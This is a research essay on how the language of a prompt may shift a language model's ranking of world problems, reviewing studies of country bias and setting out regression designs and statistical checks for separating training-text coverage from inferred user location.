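Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, measured which country models assume when a question doesn't name one. Their test, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the name of the first president. Annotators translated the questions into twelve languages and listed the right answers for 49 places, which gave 2,156 answers. They avoided words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's. The researchers gave 32 models the questions alone and had another model identify which places' answers each response contained. Its judgements matched a person's in 92% of 80 sampled cases.

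The first of their two scores, global bias, measures how often the US answer turns up in languages other than English:

global bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share expected because other countries have the same answer

Suppose 8 of the 20 countries on the Spanish list had the same emergency number as the United States, 911. The expected share for that question would be 0.4, and a model that answered "911" would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each language's score is the average over its questions, and the model's overall score is the average of the language scores.

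The other score, regional bias, compares countries that share a language:

regional bias of country c = c's share of the matches in the model's responses ÷ c's share of the matches expected from the list of right answers

If Mexico had 9% of the matches but was expected to have 6%, its score would be 1.5. A score above 1 means the model overrepresents the country, and a score below 1 means the model underrepresents it.

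The US answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, compared with an expected 26%, so the average global bias was 0.24. This bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the US one unasked, while in 6.5% the US answer replaced the local one.

Models also favoured populous countries. Among countries where people speak Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A country with ten times the population of another scored about 0.19 higher, and the logarithm of population explained 41% of the variation between countries.

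If a model ranks Chagas higher in Spanish because it takes the language as a sign of where the user lives, it will more often answer for Mexico, Argentina or Spain than for Bolivia. Chagas should therefore rise less than it would for a Bolivian user, and the ranking from a Spanish prompt that specifies no place should be closer to a ranking for Mexico than to one for Bolivia.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning. They gave both versions three neutral examples, such as arithmetic, to show the base models the format. Tuning raised the US bias in every model family and tended to reduce the regional bias. The tuned models listed more answers per question, and the increase in answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because a longer list has more chances to include the US answer.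 The base models more often gave a single local answer, so testing a base model does not remove the location problem. If a base model ranks Chagas higher in Spanish, local relevance and coverage are both still possible explanations.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* gave seven models 60 short phrases on legal and administrative topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese only. A bilingual annotator recorded by hand which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses assumed. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones. The direction was the same in all seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Without that requirement, models often compared several countries or kept to general principles,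 and the share of responses to English prompts that assumed US rules was only 29% for the American models and 16% for the Chinese ones. Ranking problems also requires a single answer, so a ranking may show a model's guess about which country is meant more strongly than an ordinary conversation would.

English is not a neutral baseline either. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, had four models estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. When the English prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that most of eight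 models leaned towards the United States on a questionnaire about cultural values when the prompt specified no culture. If a model ranks dementia first in English with no country named, it may be ranking problems for Americans, and the gap between its English and Spanish rankings may owe as much to the English ranking as to the Spanish one.

These results are limited as evidence about issue rankings because models may use language as a clue to place only when a question requires a place. Answering a question about tax rules requires assuming a country, but answering one about the world's problems doesn't.

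The other limit is that the results don't show whether the model is guessing where the user lives. A model might answer "911" in Spanish because it infers that the user is in Mexico, or because the Spanish words for "emergency number" appeared near "911" in its training text. Populous countries produce more text, so the preference for them fits either explanation. Telling the model where the user lives could help distinguish the two, because that information should override a guess but might not override a learned association.

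### How a guess about the user reorders the world's problems

Information about the user can change a model's list of world problems even when the language stays the same. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) in English for the three biggest problems in the world. They set up three users: one with views typical of US Republicans on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, one with views typical of Democrats on the same issues, and one who had expressed no views. ChatGPT received the views, without a party name, through either custom instructions, a text box that applies to every chat, or memory, the notes it keeps from earlier chats.

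| What ChatGPT had about the user | First problem | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Climate change | Inequality | Conflict |
| Democratic views, in memory | Climate change | Inequality and poverty | Conflict |
| Democratic views, in custom instructions | Climate change | Inequality | Authoritarianism |
| Republican views, in memory | Conflict | Economic inequality | Environmental degradation |
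| Republican views, in custom instructions | Conflict | Economic inequality | Technological disruption and misinformation |

Climate change came first for the Democratic user and the user with no stated views, and conflict came first for the Republican user, although the question contained the words "in the world" and none of the stored statements mentioned climate or war. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked how to improve the world, the answer for the Republican user with custom instructions included church programmes and enforcing immigration laws, which suits an American audience better than a global one.

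The lists come from a single answer per condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance, especially in third place. The language of a prompt is also a much weaker hint about the user than custom instructions, which are there for the model to use. The study makes it plausible that a guess about the user could reorder an issue ranking, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be if the guess came from language.

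### Adding a scope statement

The simplest remedy is to state in the prompt whose interests count, with a sentence such as "Judge importance for the world as a whole, counting people in every country equally." The prompt should leave open what makes a problem important. Asking the model to rank diseases by annual deaths would test its recall rather than its judgement, and could miss any influence of coverage on that judgement.

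The experimenter should ask the question with and without the scope statement in each language. Suppose Chagas ranks ninth of ten diseases in English either way, but in Spanish it ranks fourth without the statement and seventh with it. The statement has then reduced the gap between the languages from five places to two.

The three lost places could reflect either location inference or coverage. Location inference seems likely because the Spanish training text is the same in both cases. But phrases like "the world as a whole" often introduce global statistics, so the statement could also make the model's ranking depend more on death tolls and less on how much the training text discusses each disease. In that case, the statement would be reducing a real effect of coverage. The two remaining places are also ambiguous, since the model may have followed the instruction only partly, as ChatGPT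 seems to have done when it recommended church programmes for the world.

One check is to change the scope to a particular country. In both languages, the experimenter asks the model to rank the problems for people in Bolivia and then for people in Kenya. If Chagas ranks second for Bolivia and tenth for Kenya in both languages, the model can follow a scope statement. If the Spanish ranking hardly changes between the two countries, there is little reason to trust the model's ranking "for the world".

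### Stating the user's country

Another remedy is to state in the prompt where the user lives, as in "I live in Kenya." The model then doesn't have to infer the user's location, and the prompt doesn't mention the world or its statistics. This doesn't set the question's scope, since a person in Kenya can ask about the whole world. The stated country should change the ranking when the question has no stated scope, but not when it asks about the world. If Chagas still rises when a user in Bolivia asks about the world, the user's location is affecting an answer it shouldn't, and a location inferred from the prompt language could do the same.

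Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested how much stating the user's country changes a model's answers. They asked seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local, such as which of two names is more common "here". They asked each question in English and in the local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), with and without "I live in" followed by the country.

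The researchers define the *explicit–implicit localization gap* as accuracy in English with the country stated, minus accuracy in the local language without it. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models. Gemma 2 had a gap of 22 points with 27 billion parameters and 35 with 9 billion. The models could therefore answer many more questions about these places correctly than they did when the language was the only cue. Because the gap compares accuracy in two languages, it also includes any general weakness in the local language, such as Bengali.

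A single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, removed much of the gap. The list of diseases should therefore use standard medical names, because words such as "vinchuca", the insect that carries Chagas, or a regional name for malaria could suggest a place by themselves.

But stating the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped. A ranking for "someone in Bolivia" may similarly exaggerate whatever people usually write about Bolivia. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) raises the related concern that, in simulated opinion surveys, naming a country can move answers towards what people say about the country instead of the attitudes that surveys measure there. Coverage could then also affect the ranking through text about Bolivia in any language. An experimenter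 needs Bolivian disease figures to judge whether the ranking for Bolivia is right.

Other studies kept the country fixed and changed the language, which comes closer to isolating the effect a coverage test needs. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas about subjects such as arranged marriage and challenging a manager, and had two other models score how individualist the advice was from 1 to 5. With the country stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. On a rough comparison, naming the country had a larger effect than changing the language in all three models.

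The remaining language effects are small, and neither would clearly stay statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. The effects also go in opposite directions, which is evidence against shared training text as the cause. If most Hindi or Korean text favored certain advice, models trained on similar web pages should shift in the same direction. Chance or differences in tuning seem more likely explanations.

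In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) found that stated context did less to override language. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages, with a fixed nationality in the system prompt, such as "You are a person from Mexico". They scored agreement between languages on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

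| Model | Agreement with no nationality | Agreement with a fixed nationality (average) | Answers matching the nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.32 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.58 | 0.62 | 58% |

Specifying a nationality in the prompt barely increased agreement between languages. Some of the disagreement is probably error, since agreement was lower among languages with less text on the web. But Resck and colleagues also examined the models' provisional answers at successive layers. In Llama, answers typical of a country became more common towards the later layers, and for every country except Algeria the increase was steepest when the question was in that country's language. The researchers call this implicit personalisation, but the same pattern would appear if Spanish words led the model to produce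 what Spanish text mentions, without any guess about the user. Coverage in this sense more easily explains the language effect that remains when the prompt specifies a nationality.

The results of Veselovsky and colleagues are compatible with those of Resck and colleagues, because stating a country can make local answers much more common in every language while a model still gives different answers in different languages. Model size probably matters too, since the three models in the study of fixed nationalities are small by current standards, but larger models also fail at times. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with the country written into the prompt. Among the more accurate models, those with fewer errors tended to have a larger share of US answers among their errors.

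*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* named the country in every prompt, so the model didn't have to guess it. This may be one reason why the paper's scores for states and societies barely changed under translation.

### Crossing every language with every country

The full design combines the two remedies by asking the question in every prompt language, with each stated country and with none. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used a small version, with prompts in English or Chinese that stated an American culture, a Chinese culture or none. The table below uses invented ranks for Chagas in a list of ten diseases, on an unscoped question, to show what each explanation predicts if it alone determines the ranking.

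| Stated country | Coverage alone: English | Coverage alone: Spanish | Location alone: English | Location alone: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Bolivia | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Spain | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Kenya | 9 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Coverage and location inference make the same prediction when no country is stated. When a country is stated, coverage predicts the same gap between English and Spanish in every row, while location inference predicts no gap. When the question is about the world, coverage's predictions don't change, but location inference predicts that Chagas will rank ninth everywhere, provided the model follows the scope statement.

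A real model will probably show both effects. Chagas might rank two places higher in Spanish whatever the stated country, and several places higher for Bolivia in both languages. A regression can estimate the two effects together. A gap between languages that appears for every stated country could still come from a bad translation or uneven tuning, so the experimenter should also check that the gaps follow the differences in coverage share.

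The design needs 18 versions of the question in each language, because the eight versions that name a country and the one that names none are each asked with and without a scope statement. If each version needed the 17,400 requests of the pairwise design for 30 problems, one language would take 313,200. Full rankings need far fewer requests and could be used for most of the combinations, with pairwise choices for a few.

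Some combinations of language and country are also odd, such as a question in Swahili from Bolivia, and a model might respond to the strangeness of the prompt. Using countries where people speak more than one language reduces this problem. A Kenyan could easily ask in either English or Swahili, and the disease burden is the same in both cases, so a difference between the two rankings can't reflect a difference in local relevance. A Spanish speaker in Kenya is less common but still plausible, and a short reason, such as having moved there for work, makes the prompt more natural.

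Crossing languages with countries doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Eriksson and colleagues crossed Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey with their four languages. Local-language prompts sometimes made a model's estimates for the four societies differ more, but the added differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models. In their main test, which was in English, the models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey results did. If stating a country similarly changes a disease ranking too little, the model may still infer location from the language, and that inference will look like an effect of coverage.

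### Countries that share a language

Languages spoken in several countries are especially useful when those countries have different diseases. People in Bolivia, Spain and Equatorial Guinea all use Spanish. Bolivia has a lot of Chagas, Equatorial Guinea has a lot of malaria, and Spain has little of either. A model's Spanish training text is the same whichever country the user states, so if the model's rankings in Spanish differ between these countries, the difference must come from the stated country.

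The user in Equatorial Guinea is the most informative case because the two explanations predict opposite results there. If Spanish text covers Chagas more than malaria, a ranking based on coverage would put Chagas above malaria, while one based on local relevance would put malaria far ahead. For the user in Bolivia, both explanations predict a high rank for Chagas, so that result would do little to distinguish them. Similar comparisons are possible in French, between users in France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in Portuguese, between users in Portugal and Mozambique.

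The comparison only works if the model can tell the countries apart. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire in the survey used by Eriksson and colleagues, but none of the four models in the study reproduced the difference between the two countries' norms, in English or in Arabic. Countries' diseases differ more than their norms about everyday behaviour, and the differences are better documented, so models should do better with them. An experimenter can check this by asking the model directly which diseases are most common in each country.

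Languages shared by several countries can also show which country a model's answers default to. Eriksson and colleagues compared each model's ratings when no society was stated with its ratings for each of the 90 societies. A Spanish version could compare the ranking for a user with no stated country with the rankings for users in Mexico, Argentina, Spain, Bolivia and other Spanish-speaking countries. If the ranking with no stated country closely matches the Mexican one, location inference could explain much of the gap between Spanish and English. If it differs from all the country rankings in the same direction, a guess about one country is a poor explanation. The prompts should avoid regional forms such as the Argentine "vos" for "you", which would suggest a country.

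### Whether answers should agree across languages

The case for giving the same answer in every language is strongest for questions about the world. Malaria kills the same number of people whatever language someone asks in, and a bilingual user who gets two different rankings has no way to know which to believe. Language is also a poor guide to where many people live, including immigrants and international students. When the model has information about who the user is, Resck and colleagues regard answers that change with the language as a failure to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement of company policy, allows localization to affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", which fairly clearly covers a ranking of the world's problems.

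Most users won't specify a scope, which is one reason to adapt answers to the language of the question. Roughly nine in ten native Spanish speakers live in the Americas, so an answer that fits the region may help more of them than a world ranking would. A model can also be perfectly consistent across languages by giving everyone the American answer, and the US default in LocQA suggests that identical answers may arise this way. Resck and colleagues, who trained models to agree more across languages, warn that such training could impose one culture's answers on all.

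In medicine, the right answer can depend on where the patient lives. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of a chatbot for women in India. A benchmark marked down the chatbot's dietary advice because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. Treatment guidelines can also differ even where doctors have the same research. For osteoporosis, American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty more. A benchmark translated from English may therefore count an answer that is right under the local guideline as an error.

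A third argument is that following coverage can make a ranking more accurate. Doctors who treat Chagas write largely in Spanish and Portuguese, and they may describe its late heart damage and undiagnosed cases better than English text does. If English text understates the disease, a Spanish prompt could produce a more accurate ranking even when the question is about the whole world. Coverage is also some evidence of harm, because people tend to write more about larger problems. If a model can't recall how many people two diseases kill, ranking them by coverage is better than guessing.

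This is a good reason to learn from Spanish text, but a weak reason to give different answers in Spanish and English. The model has trained on the Spanish text whichever language the user writes in, so if that text is the better source on Chagas, it should raise the disease in the English ranking too. A model may be unable to use in English what it learned in Spanish, but that would only explain the difference, not make it desirable. Even after any plausible correction for undiagnosed cases, Chagas would still rank below malaria worldwide.

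Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should rest on current science regardless of language, or reflect the medical approaches that prevail in the culture of the language used. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose the second option. Researchers in language technology leaned towards the first (61% on average), though not by enough in any one country to rule out an even split.

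Among medical professionals, 35% in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States preferred adaptation, and the difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors may be more aware of cultural differences in medicine. In partial support, they found that US medical publications discuss culture most often, followed by Spanish and then German ones. Three countries are too few to say much about the cause, and all three are wealthy. The groups were also small, with 17 to 60 people each.

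The survey doesn't settle what a model should do when asked to rank issues. Its adaptation option concerned cultural ideas of illness and healing, and someone could reject that option and still want a model to tell a Bolivian user about Chagas disease. The option also tied adaptation to the language, while a doctor might prefer to adapt to the patient's country. Respondents couldn't choose to have the model first ask where the user is, which the audit of legal and administrative questions recommends. If the model doesn't ask, the audit recommends stating the assumed scope at the start of the answer. For diseases, a model could say in one sentence that its ranking is for the world and offer one for the user's country. In an experiment, a request for the user's location counts as a missing ranking, so the experimenter should record how often it happens in each language.

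## Analysing the results, with a worked example

Once an experimenter has scores, coverage shares and death tolls for a list of problems in several languages, they can use regression to estimate how closely the scores follow coverage. Regression finds the line that best fits a set of points and can estimate the influence of several things at once.

### A first equation

The simplest equation for the job is

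score(p,l) = a(p) + b · log coverage(p,l) + g · log local magnitude(p,l) + error

Here p is a problem and l is a prompt language. The score is p's Bradley–Terry score in l, and coverage is p's coverage share in l.

The constant a(p) has a separate value for each problem and includes everything that affects the problem's score equally in every language, such as how many people the problem kills worldwide. The *coverage slope*, b, measures how far a problem's score moves when its coverage rises by a given ratio and nothing else changes. The slope g measures the same for local magnitude, which is the harm a problem does where speakers of the language live. The error term covers chance, imperfect translation and uneven tuning.

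With logarithms, doubling a problem's coverage adds the same amount to its score whether the count goes from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. This matches the finding that recall rises with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) provides similar evidence from grammar, in an experiment that changed how often certain verbs appeared in conventional and unconventional forms in training text. The shift in the models' preferences correlated at 0.84 with the change in the ratio between forms, and at only 0.41 with the change in raw frequency. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher has to leave out any problem with no mentions in a language or add a small number to every count.

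The scores in each language are centred on zero, so the equation also needs a constant for each language. The example below uses the difference between two problems' scores, so it doesn't need that constant.

Local magnitude is the weak part of the equation. Spanish speakers live in more than twenty countries, and it is unclear which country's death toll to use, since models that guess a country tend to guess the populous ones. A poor choice can make coverage appear to affect the score when it doesn't. Local harm probably causes some of the coverage, because people write about the diseases around them, and it also raises the score if the model answers for the user's region. If the regression lacks a good measure of local harm, the estimated effect of coverage will include some of this effect.

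*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that a false association can remain after adjusting for a rough measure of a confounder. Swimming pool deaths rise on days when people buy more ice cream, because both rise in hot weather. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49, and it fell to −0.02 after adjusting for the recorded temperature. But when the adjustment used people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a correlation of 0.33 remained. Over 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time. Similarly, coverage could falsely appear to predict a model's issue ranking if the analysis adjusts for only a rough measure of local harm.

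More data makes this worse. The false positive rate should be 5%, but with measures that have a reliability of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a rate of 20% for one case with 120 observations and 76% for a case with 30,000, even though the underlying relationships were weaker in the larger case. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty in the estimated effect, but the regression still assigns that effect to the wrong cause. Ranking 300 problems instead of 30 would therefore not make up for bad figures on local harm.

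The regression also can't show whether harm leads to coverage or coverage leads to more recorded harm, as when a media campaign prompts more people to get tested. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that both directions can produce the same correlations. The researcher has to use other knowledge to determine the direction.

### Letting the stated country absorb local relevance

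The crossed design, which asks the question in every language for users in several stated countries, allows a better equation:

score(p,l,k) = a(p,k) + b · log coverage(p,l) + error

The new letter k is the stated country. Each combination of problem and country now has its own constant, so Chagas has one value for a user in Bolivia and another for a user in Kenya. The constant for Bolivia absorbs the disease's death toll there, along with anything else the model associates with Chagas and Bolivia, whether or not it is true. Local magnitude is therefore no longer in the equation, so errors in the death tolls can no longer affect b.

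To see why, take the difference between the scores of Chagas and malaria for a user in Kenya, first in Spanish and then in English:

Spanish difference = a(Chagas, Kenya) − a(malaria, Kenya) + b · log(Chagas text ÷ malaria text in Spanish)

English difference = a(Chagas, Kenya) − a(malaria, Kenya) + b · log(Chagas text ÷ malaria text in English)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both constants and leaves only b and the two text ratios, so b depends only on what changes with the language.

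The subtraction requires at least two languages for each stated country. Jeripity Venkata could not separate language from country for Nigeria, because English was the only language used for that country. By contrast, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to answer as people from 20 countries, using all 20 languages for each country.

The equation also assumes that stating a country has the same effect in every language, but there is evidence against this. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* found that, for the United States and China combined, naming the country in the prompt brought six models' answers 18.7% closer to that country's survey results in English but only 4.9% closer in Chinese. If stating a country also has less effect in Spanish, b will include part of the effect of the model's guess about the user's location.

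The experimenter can check for this by estimating b separately for each stated country. If the equation holds, the estimates should be about equal.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They are the gaps between the scores for Chagas and malaria on a question that leaves the scope open. The percentages are how often the model would choose Chagas over malaria at those scores.

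| Stated country | English | Spanish | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 (12%) | −0.8 (31%) | 1.2 |
| Kenya | −2.1 (11%) | −1.7 (15%) | 0.4 |
| Bolivia | −0.5 (38%) | −0.1 (48%) | 0.4 |

With no country stated, Chagas scores 1.2 points higher in Spanish than in English. Telling the model that the user lives in Kenya barely changes the English score but lowers the Spanish one by 0.9. We would expect this if the model had taken Spanish as a sign that the user lived in Latin America. Saying the user lives in Bolivia raises the score in both languages. Stating either country reduces the gap between the languages to 0.4, which removes about two-thirds of it.

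Now suppose that English text has one mention of Chagas for every 20 of malaria, and Spanish text has one for every 4. Relative to malaria, Chagas gets five times as much coverage in Spanish as in English. The coverage slope is the remaining gap divided by the logarithm of that ratio:

b = 0.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.4 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.25

Using the gap of 1.2 would have tripled the slope to 0.75 by counting the model's guess about location as an effect of coverage.

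A slope of 0.25 is fairly small. Doubling the text on Chagas relative to malaria would raise its relative score by 0.25 × ln 2 = 0.17, and so multiply its odds of winning a comparison by about 1.2. For Chagas to score as high as malaria for the English-speaking user in Kenya, its relative coverage would have to rise more than four thousandfold. The equation is unreliable that far outside the data, but the calculation suggests that malaria's lead comes mostly from something other than the difference in coverage between the languages.

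If the stated country had less effect on the model's ranking in Spanish, the Spanish figures might be −1.0 for Kenya and −0.4 for Bolivia, with gaps of 1.1 and 0.1. The average gap would be 0.6, and the equation would give a slope of 0.37. Gaps this unequal would be a sign that the equation doesn't fit, and the average would then mean very little.

### Why one pair of problems proves little

With two problems and two languages, we can always calculate a slope, whatever caused the gap. If the Spanish name for Chagas sounds more alarming than the English one, we will still get a slope, but it will give the wrong answer.

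The gap may also be due to chance. If each percentage for Kenya came from 100 independent choices, the gap of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.42, so a true gap of zero would be quite plausible. With 1,000 choices in each language, the standard error would fall to 0.13, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size. More choices wouldn't rule out a misleading translation, though, and neither does the matching result for Bolivia, because it uses the same names for the two diseases.

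Adding more problems provides a real test of whether coverage predicts which ones rise and which ones fall. In the next invented table, the ratios compare each disease's coverage in Spanish with its coverage in English, and the last column shows how its score changes from English to Spanish for the user in Kenya. Both measures are relative to malaria.

| Disease | Relative coverage, Spanish ÷ English | Change in relative score |
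|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1 | 0 |
| Chagas | 5 | +0.4 |
| Dengue | 3 | +0.1 |
| Tuberculosis | 1 | −0.2 |
| Dementia | 0.5 | +0.3 |

Dementia rises although its relative coverage is lower in Spanish, and tuberculosis falls although its coverage hasn't changed. Chagas and malaria gave a slope of 0.25, but the best-fitting line through all five points has a slope of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.14, which is hard to tell from zero. With 30 problems, a slope of 0.25 would be much easier to detect, and no single disease could determine the result.

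### Languages are not independent observations

Adding languages provides less new evidence than it seems to. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian share many translated texts, their speakers often worry about similar things, and a model probably transfers a lot between them. If Chagas disease rises in the ranking in all three, that is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Researchers who compare countries have the same problem. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated two quantities for 236 nations. The quantities had no causal connection, but neighbouring nations had similar values. When this similarity was strong, an ordinary regression found a relationship up to 77% of the time. When the similarity came from shared cultural ancestry instead of location, the rate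 reached 36%. Common remedies, such as a separate constant for each language family, left the rate above 50% when neighbours were strongly similar. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations with a method that allows nearby and related nations to have similar results, and half were compatible with no association.

Allowing for how languages are related can change a conclusion considerably. The economist Keith Chen found a well-known correlation: people save less if their language requires them to mark the future tense, as English does. Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015), in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, tested whether the correlation held after allowing for relationships between languages. It generally weakened, passing several of the tests but losing statistical significance under the strictest ones. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*,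 later studied individual speakers of English and Dutch, and concluded that using the future tense makes people discount future rewards less, the opposite of the original hypothesis.

For issue rankings, a researcher can give each language its own slope and each language family a shared component, then estimate the average slope and its uncertainty. With few languages, this estimate may be very uncertain. *Computational Typology* (2025) similarly estimated how two features of grammar correlate, with one correlation between language families and another within them. The within-family correlation was 0.50, with a plausible range from −0.67 to 0.98.

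Repeated answers from one model aren't independent either, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out. Ten thousand answers about Chagas in Spanish still cover only one model, one disease and one language. For this reason, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of knowledge, gives every language and every question its own constant. It warns that ignoring such groups makes the stated uncertainty too small. Problems can form groups too. For example, malaria and dengue both spread through mosquitoes, and a Spanish text about one often mentions the other.

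### Noisy counts and chance findings

Random errors in the coverage counts usually push the slope towards zero. This matters more when comparing languages than when analysing one, because subtracting one language's coverage from another's removes much of the real variation but keeps the errors from both. Suppose the true differences in log coverage between Spanish and English have a variance of 0.5 across problems, and counting errors add 0.1 for each language. The measured differences then have a variance of 0.7, of which five-sevenths is real, so a true slope of 0.25 will be estimated at about 0.18.

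Counting in two separate sources, such as a web corpus and Wikipedia, gives a rough idea of how large these errors are. But if both counts use the same incomplete list of Spanish names, they will be wrong in the same way, which could raise or lower the slope.

Testing every problem separately also produces false positives. Comparing seven languages with English on 30 problems gives 210 differences, and about ten would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if language had no effect. A researcher could still find a plausible explanation for most of those ten. It is safer to make the average coverage slope the one main result and treat movements of particular problems as ideas for later tests.

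The experimenter can also find a false result by varying the setup. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number in the prompt pulled models' estimates towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other defensible choices, and the results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a strong effect in the opposite one. Vaccaro notes that someone could pick three models from different companies that all showed the expected effect and present them as confirming each other. This danger is particularly relevant to language models because an extra trial takes seconds and costs very little.

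### Checks on the coverage slope

One check is to shuffle the language labels and estimate the slope again, for example by pairing the Spanish rankings with the Japanese coverage shares and the Japanese rankings with the Russian ones. The researcher should keep each language's coverage shares together, so that only their pairing with the rankings changes. With five languages there are 120 possible arrangements, so the correct one would give the largest slope by chance less than 1% of the time. With three languages there are only six, so this would happen by chance one time in six.

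Shuffling the language labels freely treats all languages as interchangeable, but related languages aren't. A stricter test swaps labels only within a language family. If the Spanish ranking follows Spanish coverage no better than it follows Portuguese coverage, the model may be responding to something the two languages have in common, such as a region.

A researcher can also judge the slope by comparing it with slopes for things that shouldn't matter. In *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, Roberts and Winters (2013) show how easily cultural data produce false links. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per person also produce more serial killers and rampage killers. Roberts and Winters praise a study of genes and tonal languages for comparing its proposed link with thousands of other links between genetic and linguistic features. For issue rankings, a researcher could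 replace coverage with the length of each problem's name in each language. If name length predicts the rankings as well as coverage does, the coverage result is weak evidence that the rankings follow coverage.

The test is stronger if it includes problems whose coverage is out of proportion to their harm. If the most covered problems are also the most harmful, coverage and harm predict the same ranking. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* is a good source of such problems because it compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their news coverage. Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025) reports that heart disease, cancer and diabetes get far less attention than their death tolls would suggest, while violence gets far more. These figures are for American news, so a researcher would still have to count mentions of the same causes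 in each language's training text.

The best problems for comparing languages are covered much more in one language than in others but do no more harm to its speakers. For example, a famous footballer's illness could lead to a lot of text about a rare disease in one language. If the model ranks that disease higher in that language, local relevance is a poor explanation.

Holding out languages tests whether the slope predicts anything new. The researcher estimates the slope, b, from some of the languages and uses it to predict how the ranking will change in a language left out of the estimate. With a slope of 0.25, a disease with three times the relative coverage in Japanese should score about 0.27 higher there. These predictions should be more accurate than a prediction of no change. The test is too easy if the held-out language is Portuguese and the others include Spanish. But a language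 from another family isn't necessarily very different from the others. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) found that a language's closest match in grammar belonged to another family in 32% of cases. For issue rankings, it would be more sensible to hold out the language whose coverage shares are least like the rest.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

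Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, which limits the search for a pleasing result. In the template that Vaccaro proposes, they give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rule for handling refusals, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. For a coverage study, they should add the list of problems, the names to be counted for each one, the measure of harm and the smallest slope of interest.

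Preregistration is weak here because anyone can query an existing model before registering a plan and nobody will know. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to the analysis and then running it on the next suitable model released. They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, models compared the calories in people's food diaries for two consecutive days, though nothing had changed between those days.

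Across 20 models and 11 setups, about 73% of the setups that produced a false finding on one model did not produce it on the next. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven setups that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce it on the new one.

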